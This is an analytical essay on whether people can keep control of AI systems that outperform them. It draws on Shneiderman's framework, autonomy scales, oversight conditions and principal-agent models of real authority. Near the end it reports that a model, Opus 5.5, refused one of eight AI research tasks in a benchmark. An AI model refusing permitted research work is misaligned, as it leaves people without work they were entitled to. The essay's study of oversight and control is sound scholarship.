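# Human control and automation when AI outperforms its overseers

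## The claim that people can keep control of highly automated systems

Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists study how people control machines that do work people used to do. Automation means the share of a task's sensing, analysis, decision and action that a machine carries out. Human control means people's ability to make outcomes follow their informed purposes. They exercise it by setting goals, judging the machines' work, intervening and answering for results.

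Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and an early figure in the study of how people use computers, argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that a well-designed system can be high on both. With this independence claim, he rejected the view, held by many engineers for decades, that automation could increase only if human control decreased.

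The claim is easiest to believe of machines that do what a person could have done, only faster or with less effort. But some machines now show superhuman performance, which means they do a given task better than the best people. A chess program on an ordinary phone plays better than the world champion, and strong players who study its moves cannot always work out why the moves are good. The term applies to each task separately, so a program can be superhuman at chess and unable to drive a car. Can overseers, the people or groups whose job is to direct, judge or stop a system, keep a high degree of control over it when it does the task better than any of them and they cannot follow how?

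Whether people can keep control has become a practical question because they now delegate entire long tasks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan write that developers usually evaluate these agents on the final output, and that users generally do not see the steps in between. Even when users do see the steps, they may find them mysterious, because the steps can differ so much from how a person would do the job. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine coding agents that produced only machine code, with no source code for a programmer to read. They think software engineers would find such agents dystopian, and they want developers to build agents whose sources, assumptions and methods people can inspect.

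Shneiderman did not have in mind AI that outperforms its overseers. In a 2021 essay, he told readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), a short summary that shares its title with the 2020 paper, mentions "superhuman capabilities", but these are what a person gains from a good tool. Even if he is right about human intelligence in general, the chess program still beats everyone at chess.

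### Ten levels on one line

The scale that Shneiderman wanted to replace comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. The scale's ten levels, in the condensed form that later writers use, are as follows.

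| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
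| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Up to level 4, the person chooses what to do. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 on, the person learns of the action instead of deciding on it, and by level 9 the computer decides whether to inform them at all. The levels are worded so that more automation means less control, and a designer who adopts the scale accepts this trade-off before looking at any particular machine. The US Society of Automotive Engineers followed the same pattern in its levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car matches a human driver in every situation.

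*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined earlier work by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can then choose a level of automation for each stage. For example, software for reading X-rays might collect and analyse the images almost unaided and leave the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor.

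Shneiderman thinks the refinement still implied that full automation is the goal. That seems ungenerous, since Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent, which allows for automating very little. His case against the way people used the levels is stronger. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected, and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board called the levels unproductive as a roadmap for development. The refinement also keeps the old scale within each stage, so more automation still means less human control.

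### A second axis

Shneiderman, who admits his own textbook had repeated the single line, adds a second axis. Automation runs from low on the left to high on the right, and human control from low at the bottom to high at the top, which gives four quadrants.

Clocks, mousetraps and land mines belong in the lower left, with little automation and little human control. The upper left, with little automation but high human control, is for activities people value doing themselves, such as riding a bicycle, playing the piano or baking. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers go in the lower right because they act automatically, without anyone controlling them at that moment. Shneiderman wants designers to aim "often, but not always" for the upper right, where automation and human control are both high. He describes the systems he hopes to find there as reliable, safe and trustworthy. He thinks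 complex, poorly understood tasks in changing circumstances need this combination, while tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gear, can do without much human control.

Shneiderman marks a danger region at the far end of each axis, one for excessive automation and one for excessive human control. His main case of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a flight-control system called MCAS that relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the airflow. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and the pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. Two of the aircraft crashed. Excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. To prevent these, he recommends interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions. For example, a breath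 test can stop a drunk driver from starting a car, and a jet's thrust reversers will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

Each of the interlocks takes a choice away from the person at the controls, such as using reverse thrust in flight, which a pilot would not want to do. Shneiderman counts this as an improvement, so he evidently prefers that people have less than the maximum amount of control. He judges the right amount by whether they achieve what they were trying to do.

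Cars show how he expects designs to move across the chart. The car of 1980 had modest automation and high human control. The self-driving car of 2020 had high automation and, in his judgment, too little control. He hopes for a car in 2040 that is high on both, though much of the control would belong to people outside the car. He expects drivers to need less control and regional centers to provide more supervision, with staff managing the flow of thousands of cars much as air-traffic controllers manage planes.

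### The pain pump, the elevator and the camera

Shneiderman illustrates all four quadrants with one device, the pump that delivers pain relief to patients after surgery, with severe cancer or in a hospice. The simplest design is a bag of morphine that drips at a fixed rate. It has little automation, and the patient cannot control it.

If designers add only automation, the machine picks the doses. It can vary them with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. Shneiderman points out that the sensors cannot detect how much pain the patient feels.

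Adding control alone gives the patient a trigger to squeeze for each dose. The patient could then overdose, so the design includes an interlock. After each dose, the pump typically blocks another for six to ten minutes, and it also caps the total over one to four hours.

The design for the upper right keeps the trigger, which the patient squeezes to ask for relief, and adds more automation. Sensors and machine learning choose a suitable dose based on facts about the patient and the disease, and prevent an overdose. The patient can get an explanation of how the pump works and why it limits the drug. Staff at a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps at once, deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the records to improve the next generation of pumps.

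The design is persuasive, but the patient controls only a narrow part of the process. With the simple trigger, a squeeze outside the lockout period delivers a dose. With the advanced pump, a squeeze requests a dose and the machine determines how much to give. Shneiderman rates both designs high on human control, though one could reasonably argue that the patient has a little less of it in the second. It still looks like control because patients care about whether the pain has eased, and they remain the best judges of that. They cannot judge whether a dose is safe, so that is left to the software and the staff who check its records.

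The elevator divides the work in a similar way. A passenger presses a button, sees it light up, watches the floor numbers change and hears a tone on arrival. The rest is automatic. The doors open only at a floor, triply redundant safety systems keep the car from falling, and an algorithm positions multiple cars according to the time of day and the number of passengers. Firefighters and moving crews have override controls. Passengers know nothing about the algorithm and do not need to, because they can see which floor they have reached.

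Users of a phone camera can also correct the machine. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the screen shows roughly how the picture will look. Sometimes the camera focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it. A user who notices can refocus it by touching the person's face on the screen. This override takes only a second, but it depends on the mistake being easy to see.

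### The conditions and the concessions

Shneiderman claims that good design can keep people in control of highly automated systems, but the interfaces must be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. He sets out what this requires in a list of design rules, the "Prometheus Principles". Users should have a continuous view of the objects and actions that matter to them. Their actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible, and each should produce a visible response. The machine should show its progress and report when it has finished. The reason he gives in the 2021 essay is that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what will happen, because they are responsible and the machines are not. His model is the computer desktop, where a user drags a file to the trash and sees it disappear.

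He wants institutions around the interface: audit trails that let investigators reconstruct a failure, managers who report near misses, and independent bodies that certify products. These give people who may never touch the machine a kind of control before and after the event.

Shneiderman expanded the framework into a book in 2022, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines, reviewed it favorably. The reviewer in the society's *Book Review* (2022) took the aim to be the maximum automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. On that reading, supervision comes first and limits automation. Even with all these conditions in place, the two axes may therefore not be fully independent. A designer might raise both for a long time and still reach a point where raising one further reduces the other.

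In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), two researchers at the University of Siegen, see an inherent conflict between giving a person control and building a machine that largely controls itself. In their view, human-centered models resolve this conflict only by demanding limits on the machine. They also doubt that transparency would help much, because true control "requires a deep understanding of what is going on", and a machine that explained everything as it worked would overwhelm the person with information. The person would then be blamed without having had control, which they call pseudo-accountability. The claim that control requires deep understanding is too strong as a general rule, since elevator passengers get where they want to go while knowing almost nothing about elevators. It is more convincing when a person must take over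 partway through a task. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl give the example of an automated car that reaches its limits and returns control to the driver, who has a few seconds to look up, grasp the situation and carry out the right maneuver.

Shneiderman concedes that some tasks, such as deploying an airbag or operating defensive weapons, need action so fast that no one can intervene. For these he relies on very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use, so people can exercise control over an airbag only before or after the crash. He also leaves open two problems that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described in 1983 as ironies of automation. Automation can erode the skills that people will need when it fails, and people find it hard to stay alert when they have little to do. Both problems matter to his claim, because more automation could reduce human control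 in these ways even though the override button is still there.

His last concession is that the field had no objective measures of the levels of control and automation in 2020, and he named developing them as an important direction for research. Until such measures exist, placing a device on his chart is a matter of judgment, and nobody can plot a hundred real systems to see whether control and automation vary independently. The paper's examples can show that high automation sometimes occurs together with something most people would call control, but not how often this happens or whether it remains true as tasks get harder.

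### A supertool without intentions

Shneiderman has not changed his position since chatbots and agents arrived, and he now calls AI a "supertool". In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a letter to an online discussion group, Shneiderman (2026) reports that he wrote to Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, that people have agency, goals and intentions, while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". He blames the word "agent" for making computers sound human.

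He notes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users do not know about. He therefore proposes keeping the typed request and adding a panel of visible choices for goals, tone and format, so that people could recognize what they want instead of having to think of it. He believes the panel would also make clear that the user is responsible for the result.

Shah agreed that AI is by nature a tool, but objected that calling it "just a tool" may understate what is at stake in practice. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he wrote, nor does it weaken people's motivation to learn or shift credit for knowledge in ways that hide who is accountable. In Shah's view, AI systems do all of this despite having no agency, because companies deploy them as if they had it. He liked the word "supertool" and wished he had used it himself.

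*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026), the opening chapter of a handbook, describes a continuing dispute in the wider field over whether AI should be a tool or a teammate. Xu argues that it can be both, provided that humans keep leadership and ultimate authority. This condition sets a requirement for designers but does not establish whether they can meet it when a system outperforms the people in authority.

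People can lose control of a machine that has no intentions. The flight-control system on the 737 MAX had none, and the pilots still lost control of their aircraft. If only people have intentions, Shneiderman can conclude that only people can be responsible. But this doesn't show that people can keep control, because a person can be responsible for a machine they are unable to direct.

Shah's remark about what users believe they know comes closer to the difficulty. The six numbered examples in Shneiderman's 2020 paper are the pain pump, the thermostat, driving aids such as cruise control, home appliances, the elevator and the camera. In every one, the user can judge the result without the machine's help. Users can tell whether the room is warm, the dishes are clean, the car is holding its speed or the face is in focus. Not knowing how the machine produced the result does no harm, because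 the user can notice a bad one and ask for another.

Even the chess program has this feature, up to a point, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won. A player who asks it for advice in the middle of a game is worse off, because the recommended move may look like a blunder and the player cannot independently tell whether it is one. The paper mentions one system that put its users in that position, Google Flu Trends, though not among the six examples. It forecast influenza outbreaks so that health officials could send resources to the right places. It worked for a while, then went wrong as people's search habits and the search algorithms changed, and Google withdrew it. Officials could not tell from a forecast whether it was right. Shneiderman rightly presents this as a lesson in the overconfidence of programmers. It is also a case of high automation in which the people relying on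 the result could not judge it when they needed it, and his paper has no example of people keeping control under those conditions.

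## What "independent" and "control" mean

People who agree with Shneiderman that automation and human control are separate dimensions can mean quite different things by it. The weakest claim is that the concepts differ, because automation is how much of a task a machine carries out and control is how far people can make the outcome follow their purposes. Almost nobody would dispute this, but two different quantities can still be related so that neither can change without the other. The lengths of day and night, for example, always add up to 24 hours. An engineer who believed in the old ten-level scale could likewise accept that automation and control are different concepts and still think that more of one always means less of the other.

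A stronger claim is that designers can change either of the two without changing the other. In a half-empty elevator, for example, there is room to add passengers or freight without removing any of the other. But the elevator has a weight limit, so it cannot carry a full load of both.

Automation and control are compatible if both can be high together. Engine power and fuel economy are compatible, because engineers can build a car that does well on both. Among the cars on the road, though, the more powerful ones usually burn more fuel. Likewise, even if automation and control are compatible, one may still tend to fall as the other rises in the systems people build and use.

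Shneiderman's framework depends on high human control and high automation being compatible, because he tells designers to aim for the upper right of his chart, where a system has both. It doesn't depend on there being no trade-off in practice. He would probably reject that claim, since he complains that designers have often added automation at the expense of control.

In a single sentence, Shneiderman's 2020 paper goes from the "decoupling of these concepts" to a framework which suggests that high levels of both human control and automation are possible, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Anyone can draw a chart with the length of the day on one axis and the length of the night on the other, but no point will fall in the upper right corner, because the two always add up to 24 hours. Only examples can show that high levels of both control and automation are possible, and Shneiderman's,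 such as the phone camera and the elevator, show it only for tasks where users can judge the result.

Later writers have taken up different versions of the claim. In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Shneiderman's book, the philosopher Gloria Andrada takes its main idea to be that automation is compatible with human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for collaboration between people and AI, describes "two independent axes", which sounds more like a claim that each can be adjusted separately. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off a "zero-sum fallacy" and draw their own chart, with a person's dependence on AI on one axis and the mental effort the interface demands on the other. They want systems that are high on both, in which several AI agents present conflicting arguments and a person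 decides between them. Their chart allows for this combination, but they only propose the experiments that would show whether people can work this way.

Two quantities can also be defined separately but linked in practice. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) study AI agents for regulated work such as public administration. They plot autonomy, which is how much an agent does without human involvement, against agency, which is what it can see and affect. An agent can be high in just one of these. An agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries, but cannot alter any record, has high autonomy and low agency. One that updates an official database only when an official triggers each step has low autonomy and high agency.

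Safin and Balta nevertheless argue that the two are coupled. When an agent runs with less human involvement, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it will be reliable only if its powers are limited to what it can handle alone. They think an agent high on both, such as one that files contracts from start to finish, faces the highest barriers to use. Their curves are sketched rather than measured, and agency is not the same as human control. Still, having fewer chances to correct mistakes could link automation and control in the same way, even if their definitions don't.

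### Definitions that decide the answer in advance

Under some definitions, developers set an agent's autonomy when they design it, so it doesn't have to be discovered. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

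They illustrate all five roles with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page when asked. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and drafts but may be unable to edit them directly. An approver does little more than supply a password or confirm the format of the report. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

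Under this definition, more autonomy always means less user involvement, so no experiment could show otherwise and no interface could change it. But more automation does not necessarily mean less control. The consultant's agent and the approver's agent both do nearly all of the research and writing, so they are about equally automated, but the consultant has much more say than the approver. Involvement is also a poor measure of control, because a user who keeps interrupting an agent without understanding its work is very involved but may have little control.

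Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is independent of its capability, not that control is independent of automation. A developer can make a highly capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. But the test Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy doesn't fully separate it from capability. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without user help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, they rate it fully autonomous. Otherwise, they increase user involvement until it does, and rate it by how much it needed. A weak agent built to run alone would therefore get a low autonomy rating because it was weak. Shneiderman hoped for objective measures of automation and control, but this test suggests that it will be hard to measure either one without also measuring something else.

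In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face build the trade-off more directly into their five levels of agent, stating who is in control at each. At the lowest level, people control everything. As the levels rise, the system decides when to run a function, then how to run it, then which functions to run. At the highest level, the system writes and runs its own code, and the paper lists only "System" as being in control. They conclude that "the more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control".

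That is true by definition, because the levels record which decisions people have handed over. Their claim that the risks to people grow with autonomy is different, because evidence could count for or against it. Even in the top row, a person still chooses the goal, since the sample code for a fully autonomous agent takes the user's request as its input. The table covers control over the program's steps, which is only part of what people usually want to control.

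Other definitions don't build in a trade-off between autonomy and human control. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) grades autonomy by how much human intervention a system requires, but also offers an alternative measure, the diversity of situations in which the system works correctly. By that second measure, a pain pump that doses both children and adults correctly is more autonomous than one that can handle only adults, even if the patient's trigger works the same way in both. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, includes a scale whose top level is a system "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". This level describes what the system is able to do, so a system that reaches it may still have a supervisor, just as a surgeon who is able to operate alone may still have a colleague watching.

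Defining automation as the share of a task that a machine carries out also leaves open whether more automation means less human control, but only if control means making outcomes follow one's purposes. If control meant making each decision oneself, every decision handed to a machine would be a loss of control, and automation and control would again be opposite ends of a single scale.

### Control over what?

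Several frameworks treat control as divided between a person and a machine. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers, mainly on how people and AI create things together, and splits control into autonomy (choosing one's creative actions), initiative (contributing without being asked) and authority (making decisions and directing the process). The ten-level scale would blur the distinction between autonomy and initiative. A drawing program that keeps offering ideas the artist can ignore combines AI initiative with human autonomy. A storytelling program that waits for a prompt and then writes the whole story, without letting the user change it, combines human initiative with AI autonomy.

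Yet each of their three dimensions runs from full human control to full AI control, with shared control in the middle, so the person and the machine cannot both have full control on any of them. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues had the same limitation. Extra dimensions let a designer divide control differently on each one, but they do not remove this tradeoff.

This is right for a single decision, since a writer doesn't choose how the story ends if the program does. But people often give up a decision to get an outcome they want. With anti-lock brakes, a driver gives up control of the exact brake pressure and gets better control of the car on an icy road. Shneiderman lists these brakes in the lower right of his chart, among devices with low human control, and later in the paper among his examples of high control combined with high automation. Both placements are reasonable, because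 the first is about control of the brakes and the second is about control of the car.

Sources also disagree about spell-checkers. Shneiderman counts them among automations that designers built carefully to preserve user control, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, explaining his framework, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on control. Shneiderman's view seems better, because a writer can ignore every suggestion. But to settle such a disagreement, one must first state what the person is supposed to control and how.

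### The parts of control

People control a machine in four ways. They set its goals by choosing what it should achieve and what it must avoid. They judge its work, which means telling whether a result, or a step toward it, is good. They intervene to correct, redirect, block or stop it. They also answer for the results, so they have to explain what happened and accept the consequences.

A person can do one of these without being able to do the others. Health officials who used Google Flu Trends could ignore a forecast, but they could not judge whether it was right. Someone reading the log of a fully autonomous agent may see that it has misunderstood the request, but can only shut it off. A driver who is given back control of the car a few seconds before a crash may have to answer for it, even though no one could have prevented it in that time.

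Control can also be divided among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes layers of oversight that work on different timescales. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist can correct an error in one patient's report. A system designer can watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. The hospital might therefore have a good deal of control over the system even if the radiologist has little. This helps Shneiderman's case, because he wants people in control centers to have much of the control over cars and pain pumps, but it doesn't help if the designer and the compliance officer can't tell good work from bad either.

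Gaube and colleagues add that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough influence to carry it out. An off-switch provides the influence but not the understanding. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define more exactly what an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that four conditions are necessary and sufficient for a person to oversee effectively.

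- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work provides only a "pseudo-option", and so does a right to object in an organization that ignores objections.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.
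- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow through. People watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions are a genuine aim to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects. A racist overseeing university admissions could meet the other conditions and use the override to push down applicants of color.

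These conditions mostly concern judging and intervening, but they also bear on answering for results. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome exactly when that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this view, an overseer who does not know enough about the situation is not morally responsible, even if the job description assigns them responsibility. An employer or a court might still hold the overseer formally accountable for the results.

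People's feelings seem to follow the same pattern. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than participants with one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

A system's superhuman performance does not change anyone's intentions, and it need not affect an overseer's causal power, since a power switch works as well on a strong chess program as on a weak one. It most obviously threatens the condition of epistemic access, but Sterz and colleagues allow overseers to be ignorant of some aspects of the situation "as long as they know enough to achieve their relevant objectives". An elevator passenger easily meets that standard. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough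 in a given case, so their conditions do not rule out control over a system that nobody understands.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Economists have studied what happens when a boss has the right to decide and a subordinate has the knowledge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In its model, a person can keep all their formal authority while losing nearly all their real authority.

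A principal, such as a chief executive, works with an agent, such as a division manager. They can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither party would choose at random. The principal's best project would earn her a profit of B. The agent has his own favorite, perhaps because it would help his career or take less work. If his favorite goes ahead, the principal expects a profit of αB. The number α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, measures congruence, or how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, one worth B to her and the other worth nothing, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one.

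The principal and the agent both investigate the projects. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. The agent then makes a recommendation, and the principal decides.

With probability E, the principal is informed. She chooses her best project, whatever the agent recommends, and gets B. With probability (1−E)e, only the agent is informed. He recommends his favorite, and she approves it, because αB is better than the zero she would get from doing nothing. With probability (1−E)(1−e), neither knows anything, no project goes ahead, and she gets zero. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

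EB + (1−E)eαB.

When only the agent is informed, he has real authority. The principal could still refuse his proposal, but she would have no better alternative. The table gives her expected payoff when B is 100.

| Principal informed (E) | Agent informed (e) | How often the agent has real authority | Payoff if α = 0.9 | Payoff if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% | 89 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 94% | 89.6 | 23.8 |

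In the top row, the principal gets 80 from the decisions she understands. The agent adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 if congruence is high, and only 2 if it is low. In the bottom row, she gets 5 from her own knowledge, and the agent adds 84.6 if congruence is high and 18.8 if it is low. Her formal authority is the same in all four cases, but a fall in congruence from 0.9 to 0.2 lowers her total by 7 when she is usually informed and by about 66 when she almost never is.

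The two payoffs in the α = 0.9 column are nearly equal, so a principal who looked only at her average results would hardly notice that the agent had gone from deciding one case in ten to deciding almost all of them. He still serves her purposes, but mainly because he happens to share them, and she could do little if he stopped sharing them. An overseer of a superhuman system could likewise get excellent results while having very little control.

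Aghion and Tirole also model how much effort the principal puts into staying informed. Each unit increase in E gains her B from her own choice but loses her the αeB she would have expected from the agent's, so the benefit is (1−αe)B. She investigates until the effort of doing more outweighs this benefit. With α at 0.9, the benefit falls from 55 when e is 0.5 to 10.9 when e is 0.99. The better informed and more trustworthy the agent is, the less reason she has to check. More automation may therefore lead to less control in practice, even if nobody changes the rules or removes the override, because checking a good system is seldom worth the effort.

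With α at 0.2 and e at 0.99, the benefit is still 80.2. The principal would badly want to check, but if checking were extremely hard, as it is for overseers who cannot follow a system's work, she would be informed only 5% of the time.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. A principal with many agents learns less about what each is doing, a concern for a control center that monitors hundreds of pumps. When a decision is urgent, the principal investigates only briefly and is more likely to approve whatever the agent proposes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives an extreme case in which trading algorithms destabilize a market before the traders who have authority over them can react.

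### Where AI may break the model

The model was meant for firms, and several of its assumptions are doubtful when the agent is an AI system. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but a chatbot may offer a plausible recommendation whether or not it has any basis for one. A little effort also always gives the model's principal some chance of learning what every project is worth, but a person who studies a superhuman system's plan may have no chance of understanding it, or may become confident in a wrong judgment of it.

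Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as a fixed number that the principal knows. An overseer who believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.2 will expect 89.6 but get 23.8. She may not find out why, since she cannot evaluate the proposals herself.

They also assume that α is positive, so that on average the agent's favorite project is better than nothing. Suppose instead that α is −0.5, with the principal informed 5% of the time and the agent 99%. She can then expect to lose 42 if she approves everything she cannot check, and to gain 5 if she refuses it. The right to refuse is therefore very valuable on its own, even to someone who understands almost nothing, provided that doing nothing is safe. She can do better still if the agent can supply evidence that she can verify, because she can reject any proposal that comes without it.

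The argument for giving the agent formal authority also changes. In a firm, a manager who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so the boss can gain more from his extra initiative than she loses by letting him decide. An AI system may not need that encouragement, in which case people could keep the right to decide and lose less by doing so. The human staff may be the ones who lose motivation instead. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans adapted this line of work to a principal who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person who expects not to decide has less reason to learn about the options. When the principal needs that person's effort, she is more likely to give the person the authority, and even to invest less in making the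 AI reliable.

An agent without ambition can still have low congruence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but misalignment can still make them behave undesirably. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that a system without ambition is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. If so, when a manager loses real authority to an AI system, that authority may pass to the people who configured it.

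Aghion and Tirole's basic model has only two parties, so it leaves out the outside vendor that trains an AI system. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organization delegating judgment to an AI system when a vendor has already shaped how that system will judge. Managers can change the prompts and the workflow, but not the vendor's training. Park applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers sign off on every decision.

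Park tested how much managers can influence a model's advice, using business decisions with two defensible options. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which developers use to instill values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since a model that users can easily talk out of one recommendation may be just as easy to talk into a harmful one. An organization that trains and runs its own model can set these limits itself. One that buys access to a commercial model still has formal authority to accept or reject the advice, but the vendor has partly determined what advice it can get.

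## Whether control requires understanding the work

A manager who takes business advice from a language model can usually follow the argument for it, even if a vendor has influenced what the model recommends. Other systems give their overseers much less information for judging the results. How much control the overseers lose depends on which of three things they don't understand: how the system reached a result, whether the result is right, or what will follow from it. A person can understand any one of these without the others.

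A system can exceed its overseer in three ways:

- It works too fast, or produces too much, for anyone to follow, though a person could carry out each step.
- Its method is opaque, but people can check its result.
- People cannot judge the result or its consequences in time to do anything about them.

### A calculator, a chess engine and an economic plan

A pocket calculator outperforms its user only in speed. Anyone with a pencil and enough patience can reproduce its answers, and can often spot a wrong one without doing the full calculation. If someone multiplies 412 by 389 and the display shows 16,000, there must be a mistake, because 400 times 400 is 160,000. An accountant can check a sample of a billion such calculations, though nobody could check them all.

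A strong chess engine's method is harder to follow. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. People can easily check whether AlphaZero won, but they would struggle to check its advice on a single move like this one, at least during a timed game. The same engine can therefore exceed people in different ways, depending on what they use it for and how much time they have.

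Suppose a government asks an AI system for a thirty-year plan covering pensions, ports and the power grid. Officials can check the arithmetic and reject a plan that breaks the budget or the law, but they cannot tell whether a plan will leave the country better off than the alternatives would. The results will take decades to emerge, and by then the government will have built the ports. Wars and inventions will also have affected the results, and nobody will ever see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

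Officials can recover some control by dividing the plan into stages. If the plan forecasts that freight traffic will grow by a tenth in three years and traffic shrinks instead, they can stop before building the second port. This helps only if early results predict later ones. A plan that neglects maintenance, for example, may look excellent for its first ten years.

### Choosing experiments

Scientists face a milder version of the officials' problem, because they often cannot tell whether an experiment is worth running until they have run it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose experiments in AI research. The model under test described each experiment in words but could not write or run the code. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single high-end AI chip and reported the results. The first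 model then designed the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same budget and coding model, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

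Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused to do one of the eight tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

If the experts had been overseers with a veto over each experiment, they would have needed to predict which experiments would succeed in order to use the veto well, and Opus 5.5 was better than they were at choosing those. Such predictions are hard for models too. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score, the newest ones closed only about half the gap in accuracy between a naive guess, which repeated the previous score, and the best that random variation would allow. The experts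 would probably have done better to let Opus 5.5 run its experiments and then check the scores.

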